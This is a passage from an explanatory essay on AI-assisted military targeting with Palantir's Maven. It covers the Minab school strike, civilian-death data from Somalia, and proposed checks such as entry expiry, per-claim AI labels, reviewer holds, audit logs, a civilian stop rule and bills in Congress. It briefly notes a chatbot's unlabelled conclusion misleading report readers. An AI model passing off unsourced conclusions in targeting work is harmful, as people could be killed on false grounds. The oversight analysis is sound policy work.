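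Linking systems can also spread errors. Before the Belgrade bombing, reviewers took a match in a second database as confirmation, although both databases held the same analyst's information. If linked systems copy each other's entries automatically, one false description may appear in four places and seem to have four independent sources. It would be safer to show conflicting records side by side, with the date and origin of each, and have a person resolve them.

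Someone still has to act on the conflict. In a letter to Hegseth on 24 July, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. One simple rule would put the entry on hold after an objection until a named person resolves it.

An expiry date for entries would go further. Commanders reportedly knew before the war that many entries were old, and used them anyway. The software would keep any entry past a certain age off strike lists until someone re-vetted it. Whoever wanted to use the entry would be responsible for the re-vetting, even if nobody had raised a doubt about it.

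The cost depends on when a force does the work. Suppose a command holds 10,000 entries on one country and re-vets each of them every three years, at two hours per entry. That comes to about 13 entries per working day, which four analysts could manage. Re-vetting all 10,000 in the last week before a war would take 500 analysts. (The figures are invented, apart from the three years, which is the shorter of the intervals that a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst described.)

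Expiry dates fail if staff renew entries without checking them. According to Kaine, the school "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst's warning. An entry should therefore be renewed only when a reviewer attaches a source newer than the last one and writes a sentence on what the building is used for. Commanders also need a way to override the block in an emergency. If they had to sign for each expired entry separately and give a reason, they could still strike an urgent target but could not easily approve a whole list at once.

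Labeling AI-derived claims would address the failure in the Chinese ship report, whose readers apparently didn't know that a chatbot had drawn its central conclusion. Software can add the labels automatically, so they take almost no time. But a single label on the whole document will soon be useless if most reports involve some AI. Readers need to know whether the chatbot corrected the spelling or identified the cargo, so each important claim needs its own label, with a link to the intercept or manifest behind it. Nobody seems to have tested such labels on intelligence staff. The closest evidence is the experiment in which links to sources made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers.

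A required source check would have a second analyst open the link and compare a report's most consequential claim with the original material before the report left the intelligence cell. This might take 20 minutes, or a day if it needed a weapons specialist, so a military could limit the check to claims that would justify using force if true. The officials who stopped the boarding seem to have made this check at the last moment, so it has worked in at least one case. It would probably have failed at Minab, because the original intelligence was correct when recorded.

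### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of 22 September 2026. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the official databases.

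Whether this adds an independent check depends mostly on what evidence the software reads. If it had reread only the target folder for Minab, it would have found the same consistent military description as a human reviewer. If it had also searched the web, it might have found the school's public website, which Hudson notes had photographs of pupils. Adding open-source material is therefore probably a bigger improvement than the AI review itself, although AI makes it practical to search for every building on a long list.

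The new check still shares weaknesses with the process it checks. If Maven attaches a school's web page to the wrong building, the target folder and the review may both repeat the mistake. Staff who expected a warning from Maven before Minab now have a better reason to expect one, so they may also look less carefully when none appears. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. If a screen rates a building "94 percent military", staff could easily come to treat that rating as verification.

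Keeping Maven from editing the database is sensible, since a mistaken edit could turn a listed school into a target. But it also means that lasting corrections still depend on the same few authorised accounts. If staff drop a school from one strike list and nobody fixes its database entry, the next planner will start from the same false description.

Central Command could measure how much the changes help by testing the new version on planted errors, including the Minab entry as it stood in February. Nobody has published results from such a test. According to The Yeshiva World, some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

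### No-strike-list software and testing standards

Before the war, Palantir already had a tool for finding protected places near a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the program searches a circle around a proposed target's coordinates and reports any school, hospital or housing in the chosen data. It always searches the global no-strike list. The user chooses the circle's size, which other data to include, and how many times staff must run the search during the targeting process. Another Palantir program can use AI to scan photographs, social-media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, which a targeting officer then confirms or rejects.

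A search like this could have saved the hospital at Kunduz, which was on the no-strike list, but staff failed to match its coordinates. The search can't find a place that nobody has listed, and according to a former Pentagon official, staff cuts had stopped updates to the no-strike lists before the Iran war. Palantir proposes to fill these gaps with newer data, such as the locations of mobile phones. But young children rarely carry phones, and a network may be down, so detecting no phones in a building is weak evidence that it is empty.

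Widening the search radius from 100 to 500 metres makes the area 25 times larger, so in a city nearly every target would produce a warning and staff would soon learn to click past the warnings. A very small radius may miss a hospital whose listed coordinates are slightly wrong. Since the user sets these limits, an officer in a hurry can pass the check by narrowing the search.

Testing before deployment takes no time during an operation. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that the Pentagon's testing office fail any targeting algorithm that recommends a strike where a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is visible. Regional commanders would also have to certify that a system had passed tests covering local aid groups and civilian conditions. Software can mistake aid convoys for military ones because aid convoys often use armoured vehicles, travel in formation and keep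 in contact with armed groups. The article suggests that a model trained on past car bombings could flag people as suspicious for loading water containers into a car, as people did before the 2021 Kabul strike. The article has no evidence that an algorithm chose the car in that strike.

The emblem test is worth having, but it needs a pass mark. A model that recognises the emblem in clear daylight pictures may miss it through dust. An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, but according to the article, this crime would not remove the duty to protect real ambulances. The test would have done little to protect the school at Minab, where the visible signs were painted walls and a sports field. A force would therefore need to test for ordinary civilian buildings as well.

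### Whether AI targeting has reduced civilian harm

Palantir presents civilian protection as one of Maven's main benefits. The best public test of that claim uses the software's first deployment in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those for the two years after. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, reported the arrival date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

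| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

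Shabibi acknowledges that other changes contributed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could explain the whole increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

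The counts also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the main collector of the data changed halfway through the later period. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths, but the same page's low estimate for declared or likely US actions in the whole campaign since 2007 is 91. Either the new analysis includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or Airwars has revised its records. The official figures are no better. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to killing only two civilians in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child in April 2018, though its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 in the first half of 2019.

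Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence of reduced harm. But the comparison doesn't show that Maven gave no benefit, because looser rules could have hidden a real improvement in accuracy. The technology has also changed a great deal. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those models had trained on footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

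In its reply to Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war and said that US forces could now fight in a "responsible, precise" way. Palantir may be right about precision, but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures on harm. A force that becomes more precise can still kill more civilians if it strikes much more often.

A case from Syria shows another way better detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi writes that the attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results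 of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was misidentifying the men inside.

### Strengthening the last check

Late reviewers would catch more errors if they had evidence that earlier reviewers lacked. For example, an independent reviewer could receive the coordinates and a recent image, but not the target folder. The reviewer would write down what the building appears to be, then open the folder to compare. This might take ten or fifteen minutes per building. The inspection experiments support separating reviewers in this way.

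A force could also require a recent image before launch. The commercial picture of the Minab school from December would have met a rule that images be less than 100 days old. New satellite coverage can take days to arrange, especially under cloud, and it takes cameras away from other work. For fixed buildings, a force that chooses when to start a war can collect the images beforehand. An image would not have helped with the Chinese ship, because the dispute was about what was inside its containers.

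A direct line from analysts to the strike commander gets warnings through faster. At Kunduz, passing on the warning took most of the 19 minutes. The analyst needs to be able to identify the target by number, so that staff don't have to work out which missile is heading for it. Analysts also need notice of which targets the force is about to strike. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target got that notice too late. The main drawback is that some calls will be mistaken and cause needless interruptions.

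The most powerful late remedy is to give reviewers the authority to halt a strike. A reviewer who could hold one strike for 24 hours would not have to persuade a commander who wants to proceed, as a purely advisory reviewer must, although the commander could still override the hold in writing. In the hypothetical example used earlier, independent reviewers objected to about 53 of 912 targets, so holding each of those strikes would delay about 6 percent of the total by a day.

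There is little direct evidence on how forces use such authority. In one case from Air & Space Forces Magazine, Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town attacked the convoy he was escorting. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he and his wingman held back because their bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings and the fire didn't seem to be hurting anyone in the convoy. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. This is Cantwell's own account of a decision that turned out well, but he had a clear view and the freedom to refuse, which many reviewers of AI-assisted targets lack.

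### Logs, audits and a stop rule

Investigators can't learn much about AI's part in a strike if nobody recorded it. In 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when pressed, the department said it was impossible to determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

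A useful log would show objections, the sources each reviewer consulted, which version of the software staff used, and what it displayed. Software can record nearly all of this without taking up anyone's time. Just Security's article also proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms contributed to an incident of civilian harm, including those that only supported a decision.

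Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian harm. In the latest, published in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The department can therefore investigate and admit serious harm, but these findings came more than a year after the attacks, much too late for commanders who might have been repeating the same mistake. Audits of random samples of approved targets, done within days, would be more useful to them.

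Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of what the system did. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails more often than an agreed limit allows. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety or legality.

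The rule would have put pressure on the Pentagon to explain Minab within weeks. It would have to let outside evidence trigger a pause, because otherwise a force would have a strong reason to admit nothing. An enemy could then invent atrocities to get a useful system switched off, so someone independent would have to assess the evidence quickly.

Hudson's rule may also suspend the wrong thing. If the US had stopped using Maven on 1 March, planners would have gone back to slower tools that drew on the same outdated database. It would probably have been better to pause strikes on fixed buildings whose database entries nobody had recently re-vetted. Other strikes could have continued, and the pause on each building would have ended as soon as someone checked its entry.

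Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls for a much broader halt, in which companies and states would stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. This would remove the errors that AI introduces, such as the false report on the ship, but also the tools that could have compared old and new images of Minab. The mistakes at Kunduz and Belgrade happened without any known help from AI, so a halt might not prevent similar ones.

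### The cost of delay

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, argues that restrictions on strikes can also lead to deaths. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the head of Central Command at first had to approve every bomb dropped in Afghanistan, and that restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Planners also told him that approval to strike an Islamic State target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015.

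This is a serious objection, because deaths caused by delaying a strike matter as much as deaths caused by a mistaken one, though they are much harder to count. But Deptula blames the 45 days on a policy that required complete certainty of no civilian harm for some targets. It usually takes far less time to find out what a building is. The objection is strongest for people and vehicles that may leave within minutes, and weak for buildings, which don't move.

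Faster software should also leave more time for checks, such as fifteen minutes to look at a new image. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

In a war with China, Deptula expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and thinks tools for protecting civilians would not apply. He is probably right about the many targets that would be invasion forces or commanders in deep bunkers, with few civilians nearby. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article replied that speed brings a much higher risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. At 10,000 targets a day, even the ten-minute review of each would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, so most of the checking would have to happen before the war.

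Striking more targets may not win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This weakens the assumption that a force always loses something important by striking fewer targets, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

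### The hearing and the bills in Congress

Feldstein was one of five witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws. The other witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions.

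The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 comes closest to closing the gap in the current rules. According to Hudson, the bill would require the Pentagon's AI policy to cover software that helps develop targets, choose weapons or recommend strikes. This would clearly include Maven. A defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* linked the proposal to the use of such systems in Iran. But the Pentagon would still write the policy, and the bill would not automatically suspend a system after a disaster.

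Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would require records good enough for a later review of each engagement, continuous monitoring to show when a system needs retesting, and near-real-time feedback to operators on the quality of the data behind the system's output. This feedback could directly address outdated entries. The bill would also make a designated commander accountable however much AI contributed to the choice of target.

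The HALO Act's definitions limit its effect. It covers AI that generates or recommends targets, but only in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems, and Maven is probably neither. The designated commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who is often furthest from the evidence. The bill allows that officer to answer for a "class of engagements", so one general could be accountable for hundreds of strikes without examining any of the targets.

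A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of its defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the rules include a study of how AI use affects essential military skills, which could show whether analysts are getting worse at checking images themselves. The House version is more limited, and it is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the rules. The HALO Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.
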